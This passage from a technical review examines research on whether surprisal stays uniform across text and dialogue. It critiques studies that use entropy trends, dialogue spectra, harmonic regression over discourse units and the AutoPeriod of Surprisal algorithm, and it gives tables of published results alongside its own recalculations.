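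The later trends also depend on the set-up. For the Arabic articles, a statistical test for a steady trend found an increase with the fine-tuned model and a decrease with the original one, both highly significant. Verma and colleagues warn that such tests are very sensitive to how much of each document is included. They rely mainly on the shape of the curves, and conclude that there is no clear evidence for constancy, though they don't claim to have refuted it. GPT-2 can use the exact words of its context, while human readers forget. If text several paragraphs back helps readers less than it helps GPT-2, surprisal may fall less for them.

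Giulianelli and Fernández (2021), in *Analysing Human Strategies of Information Transmission as a Function of Discourse Context*, had found more support for a constant rate in newspapers. They used the same *Wall Street Journal* articles as Genzel and Charniak, along with two sets of English dialogues: PhotoBook, which contains written chats between pairs of players working out which photographs they have in common, and two-person conversations from the Spoken British National Corpus. They used fine-tuned GPT-2 to calculate the average surprisal per word of each sentence or utterance, both with and without the earlier text.

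To check that GPT-2 was using the content of the earlier text, they also gave it random passages as context. Compared with no context, the random passages made the sentences harder to predict and the true context made them easier.

They then fitted a regression for each corpus, controlling for sentence length and differences between documents. The percentages below follow from the regression coefficients and compare a late sentence with the first.

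| Corpus | Late sentence | Change without context | Change in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 25th | about +10% | under +1% (not significant) |
| PhotoBook | 50th | about +17% | about −6% |
| Spoken conversations | 70th | about 0% (not significant) | about −12% |

In the newspaper articles, the help from context roughly cancelled the rise in sentence-only entropy, as Genzel and Charniak had predicted. In both kinds of dialogue, the information rate in context fell. The PhotoBook dialogues would still have passed the indirect test, which shows why the logical gap matters. Players' messages became harder to predict on their own, but the help from context grew even more, because players kept returning to photographs they had already described. In the spoken conversations, utterances did not become harder to predict on their own. Giulianelli and Fernández suggest that people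 who are chatting have social aims as well as information to convey, and don't always need to be efficient.

The two studies of news disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Verma and colleagues looked at individual word positions, so their results show the steep fall in the opening words. Giulianelli and Fernández averaged over whole sentences, which would hide much of that fall within the first sentence. Both results are compatible with newspaper text in which surprisal starts high, falls quickly, and then changes slowly, although the *New York Times* curve keeps drifting down.

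A whole document may also be the wrong unit to examine, particularly in dialogue. In *Is Information Density Uniform in Task-Oriented Dialogues?*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2021) found evidence of uniformity within suitable units of context, both in written reference games and in spoken instruction-giving. This fits the finding about paragraphs, but the choice of unit also gives researchers more ways to find uniformity somewhere. The evidence would be stronger if they chose the unit before looking at the results.

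### Even around a mean, or even between neighbours?

A text can have no overall trend and still be uneven, so Giulianelli and Fernández also measured evenness within each document. They calculated a variance score (global evenness) and a squared step score (local evenness) over sentences instead of words.

For the step score, they compared each document with 100 shuffled versions. In all three corpora, neighbouring sentences were no closer in information in the real order than in the shuffled ones, so there was no sign that writers or speakers smooth the transition from one sentence to the next. This may not hold for neighbouring words, which come much faster and give a listener less time to adjust.

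Shuffling gives no baseline for the variance score, so Giulianelli and Fernández could only compare the corpora with one another. Information was spread more evenly in the newspaper articles than in the dialogues, perhaps because two speakers have to coordinate. But utterance length could also explain the difference, since an average over one or two words varies much more than an average over twenty-five. In one PhotoBook round, "Done" scored 11.3 bits in context and "nope" scored 4.2, while the longer messages, such as "A guy with a beard and big pizza", scored around 5.

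Meister and colleagues studied the same question using data from readers. They used reading times for four collections of English text: Natural Stories and Brown, where people revealed the text word by word, and Provo and Dundee, where an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They also used two sets of judgments about whether sentences were acceptable. One set, CoLA, covers 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications. The other covers 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus (BNC) that a program had translated into another language and back, which often made them slightly worse.

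If people prefer even sentences, a good measure of unevenness should predict slower reading and lower acceptability. Meister and colleagues tried several candidates, including the variance of surprisal around the sentence's own mean, the variance around the mean of the whole language, the squared step score and the single highest surprisal. They added one candidate at a time to a basic regression and measured how much it improved predictions for data the regression had not used. Higher numbers are better:

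| Measure | Dundee | Brown | Provo | Natural Stories | CoLA | BNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared step score | 1.93 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 4.88 |
| Variance around sentence mean | 2.01 | 1.16 | 2.59 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 7.56 |
| Variance around language mean | 2.37 | 1.37 | 2.46 | 0.73 | 5.64 | 11.26 |
| Total surprisal | 4.93 | 2.38 | 3.07 | 1.58 | 5.28 | 13.89 |

Variance around the language mean did better than the step score on all six datasets, by a wide margin for acceptability. This result is part of the case for using a language-wide mean. For reading times, though, the three measures of evenness differ little, and on Provo and Natural Stories, variance around the sentence's own mean did slightly better.

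The bottom row makes this result harder to interpret. Total surprisal, which ignores evenness altogether, predicted better than any of the three evenness measures on every dataset except CoLA. Variance around the language mean also contains some of the same information, because

average of (sₜ − μ_language)² = V + (μ − μ_language)²

where V and μ are the sentence's own variance and mean. Suppose that the language averages 4.5 bits per word and that every word in a sentence carries 8. The sentence's own variance and step score are zero, but its variance around the language mean is 12.25. People may dislike such a sentence because it is improbable throughout, which has nothing to do with unevenness. Since Meister and colleagues added their measures one at a time, the comparison can't separate these explanations. A regression that included both total surprisal and a measure of evenness would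 be more informative.

The better evidence for evenness comes from raising each word's surprisal to a power slightly above 1 before adding up the values, which gives extra weight to peaks. With a power of 1.5, the score for CoLA rose from 5.28 to 6.18, and with a power of 1.25, the score for the BNC sentences rose from 13.89 to 14.35. People therefore seem to find a sentence less acceptable when its surprisal is concentrated in a few words. This measure doesn't depend on the order of the values, so it gives no evidence that people care whether the peaks are next to each other or far apart.

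### A steady average of uneven texts

The best-supported claim is that average surprisal in context stays roughly, but not strictly, constant after the opening of a newspaper article, and drifts down in conversation. Individual sentences and words still vary widely around that average.

Even a constant average would reveal little about any single text. If half of all articles had the surprisal values 4, 6, 4, 6 and the other half had 6, 4, 6, 4, the average at every position would be 5, although no article was flat. Real articles differ in where their paragraphs begin and where new names appear, so most of their peaks and troughs will also cancel out in the average. A detector has to work with a single text, where those peaks and troughs remain.

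The opening fall in surprisal can also distort comparisons between texts of different lengths. It takes up a larger share of a 100-word answer than of a 1,000-word essay, so it can raise the shorter text's variance score even if both texts spread information the same way after the first few sentences.

Surprisal can also vary around a mean in different ways, even if it tends to return to it. Tsipidi and colleagues argue that these fluctuations are more than noise and may reflect linguistic structure at several scales, from fixed phrases to the organisation of the whole text.

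## Rises and falls at discourse boundaries: dialogue spectra and harmonic regression

Conversations are divided into topics, and newspaper articles into paragraphs and clauses. Any regular change in surprisal at the boundaries between these units will mostly cancel out in an average over whole documents. Finding it requires aligning surprisal values by their position within a topic or clause instead of their position in the document.

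### Two speakers and one topic

Xu and Reitter (2016), in *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, measured surprisal in 1,126 telephone conversations from Switchboard and 1,346 two-person conversations from the British National Corpus. They scored each sentence on its own with a trigram model and took the average surprisal per word. They then used a program called TextTiling to divide each conversation into topic episodes.

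With both speakers pooled, sentence-only entropy dropped at the start of an episode and then rose, as it does within written paragraphs. When the speakers were analyzed separately, the person who introduced a topic (the initiator) began with much higher entropy than the other person (the responder), and the two then converged. In Switchboard, the initiator's entropy fell by 0.036 per sentence and the responder's rose by 0.33. Xu and Reitter suggest that the initiator brings in information from outside the conversation, while the responder relies on what the two already share and gradually catches up.

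Some of the convergence comes from how the study identified the initiator. When a new episode began between two turns, the initiator was whoever spoke the next turn of more than five words. Someone who opened with "yeah" or "right" therefore tended to count as the responder, and short sentences have lower entropy per word in these corpora. When Xu and Reitter divided each sentence's entropy by the average for sentences of the same length, the initiator's fall disappeared. The responder's rise remained significant in both corpora, so the evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall.

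Xu and Reitter again reported in *Information density converges in dialogue* (2018) that the two speakers' contributions converge. But Giulianelli and Fernández point out that this line of work measured sentences out of context. It doesn't show whether the speakers also converge in how surprising their sentences are to someone who has followed the conversation.

### From a series to a spectrum

Topics start and finish repeatedly, so each speaker's information rate might rise and fall at regular intervals. The standard tool for finding such cycles is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves with different periods. The spectrum gives the strength of each wave.

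Take a series of n values, let dₜ be the distance of each value from the mean, and count t from 0. For the wave that completes k cycles over the series, with a period of n/k, calculate

aₖ = Σ dₜ cos(2πkt/n)

bₖ = Σ dₜ sin(2πkt/n)

Pₖ = 2(aₖ² + bₖ²) / n²

When k is n/2, the strength Pₖ is half of this. The calculation uses both a cosine and a sine so that a cycle has the same strength wherever it starts. With this scaling, the strengths add up to the variance score, so the spectrum shows how much of the variance comes from slow movements and how much from fast ones.

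The two six-value contours used earlier, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8, show how this works. Both have a mean of 5, so every distance is −3 or 3. For a period of two, the cosine takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1. Multiplying these by the alternating contour's distances gives −3 every time, for a total of −18. The square is 324, and dividing by 36 gives a strength of 9, which is the contour's entire variance. For the other contour, most of the products cancel, leaving a total of −6 and a strength of 1.

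| Contour | Period of 6 | Period of 3 | Period of 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Average over all orders | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 9 |

The bottom row shows a flat spectrum, in which every sine and cosine has the same strength, 1.8. The period of two has half the strength of the others because its sine is zero at every token, which leaves only the cosine. In a series with a flat spectrum, values at different tokens are uncorrelated, however far apart they are. Engineers call such a series white noise.

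A smooth contour has a spectrum that is stronger at long periods, a zigzag has one that is stronger at short periods, and a regular cycle produces a narrow peak. But even the spectrum of a single random series is never flat, because chance makes some waves several times stronger than others. A peak in one text therefore means little without a comparison to the peaks in shuffled versions.

The height of the spectrum also depends on how spread out the values are, because doubling every value's distance from the mean makes every wave four times stronger. The order of the values affects only the spectrum's shape.

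### Spectra in joint tasks

*Spectral Analysis of Information Density in Dialogue Predicts Collaborative Task Performance* (Xu and Reitter, 2017) uses spectra to study how well pairs work together in two collections of dialogues. The Map Task has 128 English dialogues in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map. The second collection has 16 Danish dialogues in which pairs discuss what they have seen and agree on a judgment. Each speaker's series has one value per sentence or utterance, so periods are measured in those units rather than words.

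The study first compared these series with simulated white noise. The noise had a flat average spectrum, while the speakers' average spectra sloped upwards, with more strength at short periods. Xu and Reitter take this as confirmation of periodic patterns, but a regular cycle would produce a peak. The slope shows only that high-information sentences tend to alternate with low-information ones, which would happen if speakers often said "okay" before a long instruction.

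A test for autocorrelation in the individual series found even less. Xu and Reitter tested each series at several lags and kept the smallest p-value, which averaged 0.23 for the Map Task and 0.27 for the Danish dialogues. In pure noise, the smallest of three independent p-values averages 0.25. Tests at different lags aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think most of the dialogues contained a cycle.

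To predict success, the study measured how much the two speakers' spectra overlapped, as a share of the total area under the curves. Pairs with more overlap did worse in both tasks. Overlap alone explained 4.5 per cent of the variation in map accuracy and 27 per cent of the variation in performance in the Danish task, although the Danish figure comes from only 16 pairs.

The study also measured relative phase, the lag between the speakers' waves. The average lag over all frequencies did not predict performance. When Xu and Reitter looked only at the peaks of each spectrum, longer lags went with better performance, but only for the maximum lag in one collection and the mean lag in the other. Trying several versions of a measure could easily produce such a result.

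Together, the spectral features improved prediction of success in the Map Task. An earlier model, based on dialogue length and how often speakers repeated each other's words and grammar, explained about 18 per cent of the variation in success. Adding spectral overlap and phase raised this to 28 per cent on dialogues held back from training.

Xu and Reitter conclude that pairs do better when they take complementary roles, with one person supplying information while the other mostly confirms it. That is plausible, but it may have little to do with rhythm. They calculated overlap from the raw spectra, and the area under a raw spectrum reflects the variance. If two speakers' information varies by different amounts, their spectra will overlap less, even if they follow the same rhythm. Shuffling each speaker's sentences and recalculating the overlap would show whether order contributed, but the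 study didn't do this.

### Position in a discourse tree

Written text has a structure even though it has no turns. In 2024, Tsipidi and colleagues proposed that this structure partly determines the surprisal contour, an idea they call the structured context hypothesis.

They tested two descriptions of structure: the ordinary division into paragraphs and sentences, and Rhetorical Structure Theory, which analyses a text as a tree whose leaves are elementary discourse units (EDUs), usually clauses. For example, "Sales fell last year, although the company opened ten new shops" has two EDUs, and the tree records the "although" clause as a concession attached to the main claim. The whole sentence might in turn be evidence for a claim in the previous one, and so on up to the full document.

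The texts were 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and 256 Spanish specialist texts on subjects such as astrophysics and law, all with existing discourse trees. Tsipidi and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each token given everything before it in the document, and derived four groups of predictors from the trees:

- relative position, which is how far through a unit the token lies
- distance to the nearer end of the unit
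- hierarchical position, which is where each unit lies within the larger unit that contains it
- the number of steps a parser would take to build the tree around each EDU

They added each group to a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single value. The baseline regression used only the token's length and the previous token's surprisal. They fitted the models on four fifths of the data and measured the average squared error on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

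Every group of predictors reduced the error significantly (p < 0.001). Relative position was the best predictor of surprisal in English, and hierarchical position was the best in Spanish. Distance to the nearer boundary helped less than relative position in both languages, which suggests that surprisal differs between the start and end of a unit, not only between its edges and its middle.

Discourse trees also predicted surprisal better than paragraphs and sentences did, but paragraphs and sentences were better at predicting how much the text before the current sentence lowered surprisal.

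The gains were small. Discourse structure has a detectable influence on surprisal, but Tsipidi and colleagues say that it accounts for only a small portion of the deviations from a constant rate. Most of the variation presumably comes from the particular words the writer needed.

### Waves that stretch

The next year, Tsipidi and colleagues proposed the more specific harmonic surprisal hypothesis, that surprisal varies periodically, with periods that match the structural units of the text. They tested it on the English and Spanish texts and on new collections in German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese.

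Their method, harmonic regression, is a linear regression with waves as predictors:

sₜ = β₀ + Σ [βₖ sin(2πkt/T) + γₖ cos(2πkt/T)]

The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and T is the longest period. The amplitude of each wave is √(βₖ² + γₖ²). Harmonic regression splits a series into waves much as the Fourier transform does, but it can also include other predictors, so researchers can test whether each wave improves the fit beyond them.

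An ordinary wave has a fixed period, but clauses vary in length. Tsipidi and colleagues therefore introduced time scaling, which replaces T with Uₜ, the length of the unit that contains the token. The terms become sin(2πkt/Uₜ) and cos(2πkt/Uₜ), where t/Uₜ is the token's relative position in its unit. The wave with k = 1 then completes one cycle per unit, regardless of the unit's length.

They fitted separate models with waves scaled to EDUs, sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. All models also included baseline predictors: the token's length in characters, the previous token's surprisal, the position in the document, and markers for tokens within one, two or four tokens of a boundary. The table gives the average squared error on held-out data, so lower is better.

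| Model | English | Spanish | German | Dutch | Basque | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.91 | 14.63 | 12.43 | 9.32 | 9.00 | 9.62 |
| Document-scaled waves | 9.92 | 13.52 | 12.29 | 9.60 | 9.17 | 9.80 |
| Paragraph-scaled waves | 9.73 | 14.40 | 12.23 | 9.31 | 9.24 | 9.55 |
| Sentence-scaled waves | 9.55 | 14.17 | 11.56 | 8.92 | 8.85 | 9.32 |
| EDU-scaled waves | 9.46 | 13.83 | 11.31 | 8.73 | 8.67 | 9.07 |
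| EDU-scaled waves, permuted surprisal | 10.80 | 15.51 | 12.86 | 9.78 | 9.32 | 9.98 |

Waves scaled to EDUs and waves scaled to sentences both improved on the baseline in all six languages. EDU scaling gave the lowest error of the four scalings in every language except Spanish, where document scaling did better. The Spanish result may not reflect a cycle, because dozens of document-scaled waves had similar amplitudes, including some with more than 40 cycles per document. A narrow spike at one fixed place, such as the first token of each text, would produce that pattern.

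For the bottom row, Tsipidi and colleagues randomly permuted the surprisal values and repeated the analysis, a version of the shuffle test. The errors rose, and the differences between scaling methods almost vanished. In English, the errors ranged only from 10.80 to 10.81. The advantage of EDU scaling therefore depends on the order of the values, and the flexibility of the waves doesn't explain it.

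Randomly permuted surprisal values can't be predicted, so the error on them is roughly the total variance of surprisal. Measured against that error, the baseline accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in English, and the EDU-scaled waves add another 4 percentage points. In German, the baseline accounts for 3 per cent and the waves add 9 points. In the other four languages, the waves add between 4 and 6 points.

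### The jump at a boundary

Tsipidi and colleagues plotted the waves against the texts and found that the strongest waves usually reached their lowest points near the boundaries between units. They then averaged the surprisal of the tokens on either side of each boundary.

| Boundary | Last token before | First token after | Tokens not next to a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| German paragraphs | 1.47 | 7.75 | 2.88 |
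| German sentences | 1.07 | 7.06 | 2.88 |
| German EDUs | 1.30 | 6.39 | 2.88 |
| English paragraphs | 1.03 | 6.34 | 2.54 |
| English sentences | 1.08 | 6.05 | 2.54 |
| English EDUs | 1.79 | 4.67 | 2.54 |

In the other four languages, surprisal is also low before a boundary and high after it. This can be consistent with the dialogue studies, in which entropy dropped when a new topic began, because those studies averaged whole sentences out of context, whereas these figures are for single tokens in context. The first word of a new paragraph can be hard to predict from the previous paragraph even when its sentence is easy to follow on its own.

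Part of the jump comes from punctuation and tokenization. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is easy to predict. The full stop can't be the whole explanation, because the token before it is also easier to predict than most, with an average surprisal of about 1.5 in English sentences (calculated from the published averages over one and two tokens). The first token of a unit is normally the start of a word, while tokens elsewhere include the later pieces of split words, which tend to be predictable. The jump would probably be smaller if first tokens were compared only with word beginnings elsewhere in the text.

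### Is it a cycle?

Sines and cosines can add up to almost any curve. After time scaling, they depend only on a token's relative position in its unit, so the regression can fit any smooth relationship between surprisal and that position. Suppose a text has clauses of 5, 20 and 8 tokens, and surprisal falls steadily from 6 to 1 in each. The time-scaled waves fit very well, even though the peaks are 5, 20 and 8 tokens apart and no pattern repeats after a fixed number of tokens.

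Real EDUs vary about as much. In English they average 13 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 9. (The study labels this figure a variance, but the corresponding figures for document length are only possible as standard deviations.) Document-scaled waves, which ignore the boundaries inside a text, gave no improvement in four of the six languages. Both facts suggest that surprisal follows the units rather than repeating at a fixed interval. The permuted control can't distinguish a position effect from a cycle, since permuting the values destroys both equally.

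The amplitudes also fit a sharp jump in each EDU better than a smooth wave. For k = 1 to 5, they are 0.37, 0.33, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12 in English, and 0.60, 0.52, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.21 in German. A curve with one sharp jump per unit has amplitudes that shrink slowly in this way, whereas a gentle rise and fall once per EDU would have nearly all its amplitude at k = 1. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that the faster waves reflect meaningful structure inside EDUs, which is possible, but a jump would produce them even without such structure.

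They conclude that the periodicity extends beyond the immediate influence of the boundaries. The baseline already includes markers for closeness to a boundary, and adding the waves still improves on it.

The markers don't appear to distinguish the two sides of a boundary, which weakens this reply. The same marker covers the last token of an English EDU, with an average surprisal of 1.79, and the first token of the next, with 4.67. The best single prediction for both is the midpoint, 3.23, which is off by 1.44 each time, for a squared error of 2.07. These are two tokens out of every 12.9, so failing to separate them adds about 0.32 to the average squared error. By the same calculation, failing to separate the second-to-last token of one EDU from the second token of the next adds about 0.15.

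The total for English is 0.47, compared with a full improvement of 0.45 from EDU-scaled waves. For German, the total is 1.06, compared with an improvement of 1.12. Both totals are somewhat too high because the baseline also includes token length, which already helps to identify punctuation. Even so, the high start and low end of each EDU could account for most of the waves' contribution, leaving little for a wave through the middle to explain.

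Separate markers for the tokens before and after a boundary would settle this point. Researchers could test for a true cycle in unusually long EDUs. If surprisal had a period of about 13 tokens, it should rise again partway through a 40-token EDU, with no boundary nearby.

None of this refutes the harmonic surprisal hypothesis, which doesn't require a fixed period in tokens. But if the period is just the length of whatever unit the writer produced, calling surprisal "periodic" adds little to the observation that units tend to begin with surprising words and end with predictable ones. That observation is well supported in all six languages.

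### Why openings are surprising

Tsipidi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call preliminary speculation. One would reconcile the pattern with UID. The channel argument assumes that capacity is constant, but other researchers have found that processing takes more effort towards the end of a phrase or an event in a story, partly because people have to fit its parts together. If capacity falls towards the end of a unit and recovers at the start of the next, an efficient speaker should send less information before the boundary and more after it.

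The other explanation is that the start of a unit is harder to predict from the earlier text because it often introduces a new person, topic or line of argument. This explanation doesn't require the speaker to be following a strategy.

*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) reports the surprisal of each word in illustrated stories in 13 languages, with and without the earlier paragraphs and the pictures. Both kinds of context reduced surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs. Since a picture can show what is coming, this fits the idea that openings are hard because the reader doesn't yet know what to expect.

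However, the comparison favours openings. When a model scores a paragraph on its own, the first word has no context, while the tenth has nine words before it, so almost any extra information will help most at the start.

Individual captions in the same study show that a picture can make a caption's content more predictable without making its first word easier to predict. For "A polar bear is swimming", adding the picture cut the surprisal of "polar" from 7.87 to 0.49, but the surprisal of "A" stayed above 10.

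Unlike the other explanation, the capacity explanation also predicts that writers choosing between two wordings will prefer the one that moves information away from the end of a unit. Testing this would require knowing the wordings that writers did not choose, as in the studies of the word "that".

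## AutoPeriod of Surprisal: looking for repeating cycles in single documents

Harmonic regression pools many texts, so it can't show whether one particular text has a cycle. The time-scaled version also needs someone to mark the clauses or sentences first. In *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoPeriod of Surprisal (APS), which analyzes one document at a time and needs no marked units. They adapted it from AutoPeriod, an algorithm for time series in general that Vlachos, Yu and Castelli published in 2005. APS takes a surprisal contour and returns the periods, if any, that pass two tests.

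APS looks for cycles that repeat after a fixed number of tokens, so it should find none in a text where the only pattern is that surprisal falls over each clause and the clauses vary in length.

### How the algorithm works

A measuring model first computes the surprisal of every token. Ou and colleagues mostly used Llama 3 8B for English and Qwen2 7B for Chinese. APS then calculates the spectrum of the contour with a variant of the Fourier method. Ou and colleagues found this variant better at detecting long periods.

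Some waves in any spectrum will be strong by chance, so APS sets a threshold. It shuffles the surprisal values 100 times, calculates the spectrum of each shuffled version, and records the strength of its strongest wave. At the 90 per cent confidence level, which the study uses throughout, the threshold is roughly the 90th of these 100 strengths, counting from the weakest. Any wave in the real text that is stronger than the threshold gives a candidate period.

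This procedure has two advantages over the earlier work on dialogue spectra. First, it accounts for the number of waves being tested. A text of 1,000 tokens has 500 waves, and some of them would pass a single-wave test by chance, so the procedure compares the real text's strongest wave with the strongest wave from each shuffled version. Second, because the first step is a shuffle test, a text can't pass merely because its surprisal values are widely spread.

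The second step checks each candidate against the autocorrelation. If surprisal repeats every 50 tokens, a copy of the contour shifted by 50 tokens should line up with the original better than copies shifted by 45 or 55. A graph of autocorrelation against shift size should therefore have a hill at 50. APS fits two straight lines to the graph in a small window around each candidate, one on each side of a dividing point. If the lines form a hill, APS moves the candidate to the nearby peak and reports it as a valid period. Otherwise it discards the candidate.

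This check is less independent than it looks, because the autocorrelation contains the same information as the spectrum. If the end of the contour is joined to its beginning, as in APS, then before division by the variance the autocorrelation at a shift of τ tokens is

r(τ) = Σ Pₖ cos(2πkτ/n)

where Pₖ is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles in n tokens. For the contour 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8, the only wave has a period of two and a strength of 9, so r is −9 at a shift of one and 9 at a shift of two. In general, each wave adds a cosine that peaks at its own period. A wave strong enough to pass the first step therefore tends to create the hill that the second step looks for, even if the wave was strong only by chance.

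The definition of a hill is also lenient. The left-hand line must slope upwards at least about one degree more than the right-hand one, but the graph doesn't have to rise and then fall, so a climb that becomes less steep also counts. Without the minimum angle, a graph that wobbled at random would bend this way about half the time.

### Television listings and interest rates

The study's main worked example is a set of television listings from the *Wall Street Journal*, with weekdays followed by channel names and short programme descriptions. The strongest wave has a period of about 53 tokens and passes even at the 99 per cent confidence level. At lower confidence levels more candidates appear, including one at about 177 tokens. Both pass the autocorrelation check, which shifts them to nearby peaks, giving final periods of 52 and 163 tokens.

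A second example, from the same newspaper, is a table of interest rates for 13 October 1989. Each entry begins with a name in capitals, such as "PRIME RATE" or "FEDERAL FUNDS", and continues with figures and an explanation. The first step finds candidate periods of 60, 99, 101, 374 and 403 tokens. The second step discards 403, merges 99 into 101, and moves 60 to 61, leaving final periods of 61, 101 and 374 tokens.

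The paragraphs in this text average 61.76 tokens, so the shortest period is probably the typical length of an entry. Both examples show that APS can find a cycle where a reader would expect one. But both are formatted lists with repeating layouts, so they provide little evidence about how writers pace information in ordinary prose.

### How many texts pass by chance?

Ou and colleagues ran APS on four collections of human writing: articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the Brown corpus of American English, the Chinese Treebank, and GCDT, a small set of Chinese texts with discourse annotation. They conclude that a considerable proportion of human language has a strong periodic pattern.

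Some texts pass the threshold by chance. If the order of surprisal values in a text has no pattern, the real order is equivalent to one more random shuffle. Its strongest wave is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 versions, so it exceeds the threshold about one time in ten, whatever the length of the text. If no text in a collection had any pattern, about 10 per cent of the texts should therefore still have candidate periods.

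| Collection | Texts | With a candidate period | Expected by chance | With a valid period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 2,499 | 221 (8.84%) | 250 | 131 (5.24%) |
| Brown | 500 | 52 (10.40%) | 50 | 25 (5.00%) |
| Chinese Treebank | 2,773 | 304 (10.96%) | 277 | 212 (7.65%) |
| GCDT | 50 | 15 (30.00%) | 5 | 13 (26.00%) |

Three of the four collections have rates close to chance. Ou and colleagues report an average of 15.05 per cent for candidates, but that average gives the 50 texts in GCDT as much weight as the 2,773 in the Chinese Treebank. Across all 5,822 texts, the figure is 10.2 per cent.

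GCDT is a real exception, since chance would produce 15 or more candidates among 50 texts only about once in 10,000 tries. Ou and colleagues suggest that genre is the reason, because GCDT covers five genres while they describe the other collections as news. But Brown also mixes genres, including fiction, and its rate is no higher than chance. A mixture of genres therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of GCDT's genres may be unusually regular.

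The rate at which valid periods arise by chance is unknown. Among texts with a candidate period, about 59 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*, 48 per cent in Brown and 70 per cent in the Chinese Treebank had at least one that survived the autocorrelation check. If a little over half of the candidates that arise by chance also survive, 5 or 6 per cent of patternless texts would have a valid period, about the same as in the two English collections. Chance could explain the whole Chinese Treebank result only if about three quarters of such candidates survived.

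The study could have measured this directly by shuffling every document and running both steps on the shuffled versions. It reports no such baseline, so we can't tell from the shares of valid periods how much of human writing is periodic.

### Periods longer than a paragraph

Ou and colleagues also compared the periods with the lengths of discourse units in the English texts that Tsipidi and colleagues had used. Many periods were around 25 tokens, about the length of a newspaper sentence. But about half were over 100 tokens, while paragraphs averaged about 70. Ou and colleagues conclude that clauses, sentences and paragraphs can't fully explain the cycles, and speculate that longer ones may come from structures that span several paragraphs, such as topics.

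Half of the candidate periods in the *Wall Street Journal* articles are 100 tokens or longer, which chance alone doesn't easily explain. In a text of 1,000 tokens, only ten of the 500 waves have periods that long. If surprisal were patternless, each wave would be equally likely to be the strongest, so only about 2 per cent of candidates should be that long.

This is hard to reconcile with the number of texts that pass. If some texts have strong slow waves and a tenth of the rest pass by chance, the total should be above 10 per cent, but it is slightly below. Perhaps fewer texts pass by chance than the threshold implies, for example because the program discards very short periods after setting the threshold. More of the detected patterns would then be real than the 10 per cent figure suggests. Running the program on shuffled texts would settle this too.

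But a real slow pattern isn't necessarily a cycle. Suppose an article has an easy passage of 60 tokens, a difficult one of 90, another easy one of 40 and a difficult one of 110. Its spectrum will be strong at long periods, although nothing in it repeats at regular intervals. The first step can't distinguish such irregular drifts from cycles, because shuffling destroys both.

The autocorrelation check removes some simple false cycles. For example, if surprisal declines steadily from start to finish, the spectrum has a strong wave with a period of half the text, but the autocorrelation has a valley at that period instead of a hill. Irregular drift can still produce a hill at some long period, particularly if the text is only two or three times as long as the period.

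Alternating between two kinds of paragraph could also produce a period longer than a paragraph. If a reporter alternates between a paragraph of narrative and a paragraph of quotation, each about 70 tokens long, surprisal could repeat every 140 tokens. The cycle would come from the ordinary structure of the article, even though no single unit is that long.

One could test for a true cycle by finding the period in the first half of a text and checking whether the same period appears in the second half. A true cycle should continue through both halves, whereas irregular drift would usually give different periods.

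### The check with harmonic regression

Ou and colleagues tried to confirm the periods using harmonic regression. In the model from Tsipidi and colleagues, they replaced the length of the discourse unit with the period that APS had found in each document, or the longest if there were several. They fitted one model to the 131 *Wall Street Journal* articles with a valid period and another to the 221 with a candidate.

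The main wave was statistically significant in both models (p < 0.001), with an amplitude of 0.20 for valid periods and 0.18 for candidates. Ou and colleagues take this to confirm that the periods are real. However, they chose each period because the text had an unusually strong wave there and then tested it on the same text, so a wave that was strong by chance in the first analysis would still be strong in the second.

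The check is only partly circular. A single set of coefficients has to fit all the articles, so waves that were strong only by chance would mostly cancel out rather than line up with one another. But the fitted wave peaks about a tenth of the way into each period, so its first peak falls near the start of the article. The steep fall in surprisal over the opening words of most texts could therefore produce some or all of the alignment, even without a cycle.

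The shared wave is also very weak. Its amplitude of 0.20 gives it a variance of about 0.02, while the baseline model's average squared error on articles with valid periods is about 16.3. The wave would therefore account for roughly 0.12% of the variation that the baseline leaves unexplained. Waves in individual articles may be stronger, since those that don't line up cancel out in the pooled model.

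As a second check, Ou and colleagues used the regression to compare groups of texts. They predicted that models with waves would have the lowest error on texts with a valid period, followed by texts with a candidate, then the whole collection, and finally texts with no candidate. They report that the results confirm this ranking, even in baseline models with no waves.

The result for the baseline models is a problem for the argument, because it shows that the selected texts are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to waves. The relevant comparison is how much the waves reduce the error in each group. The table gives these reductions, calculated from the published errors, for waves scaled to EDUs, which were the most effective.

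| Texts | *Wall Street Journal*: baseline error | With EDU waves | Reduction | GCDT: baseline error | With EDU waves | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a valid period | 16.33 | 13.78 | 15.6% | 6.87 | 6.39 | 7.0% |
| With a candidate | 16.87 | 14.14 | 16.1% | 7.00 | 6.51 | 7.0% |
| All | 18.26 | 15.18 | 16.9% | 7.25 | 6.60 | 9.0% |
| No candidate | 18.59 | 15.42 | 17.1% | 7.28 | 6.56 | 9.9% |

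The waves helped slightly less in the supposedly periodic texts than in the others. The predicted ranking also failed in one place, where the EDU model had a lower error on GCDT texts with no candidate period (6.56) than on the whole collection (6.60). Waves scaled to sentences reduced the error slightly more in the periodic *Wall Street Journal* texts (4.5 against 3.8 per cent) but less in the periodic GCDT texts.

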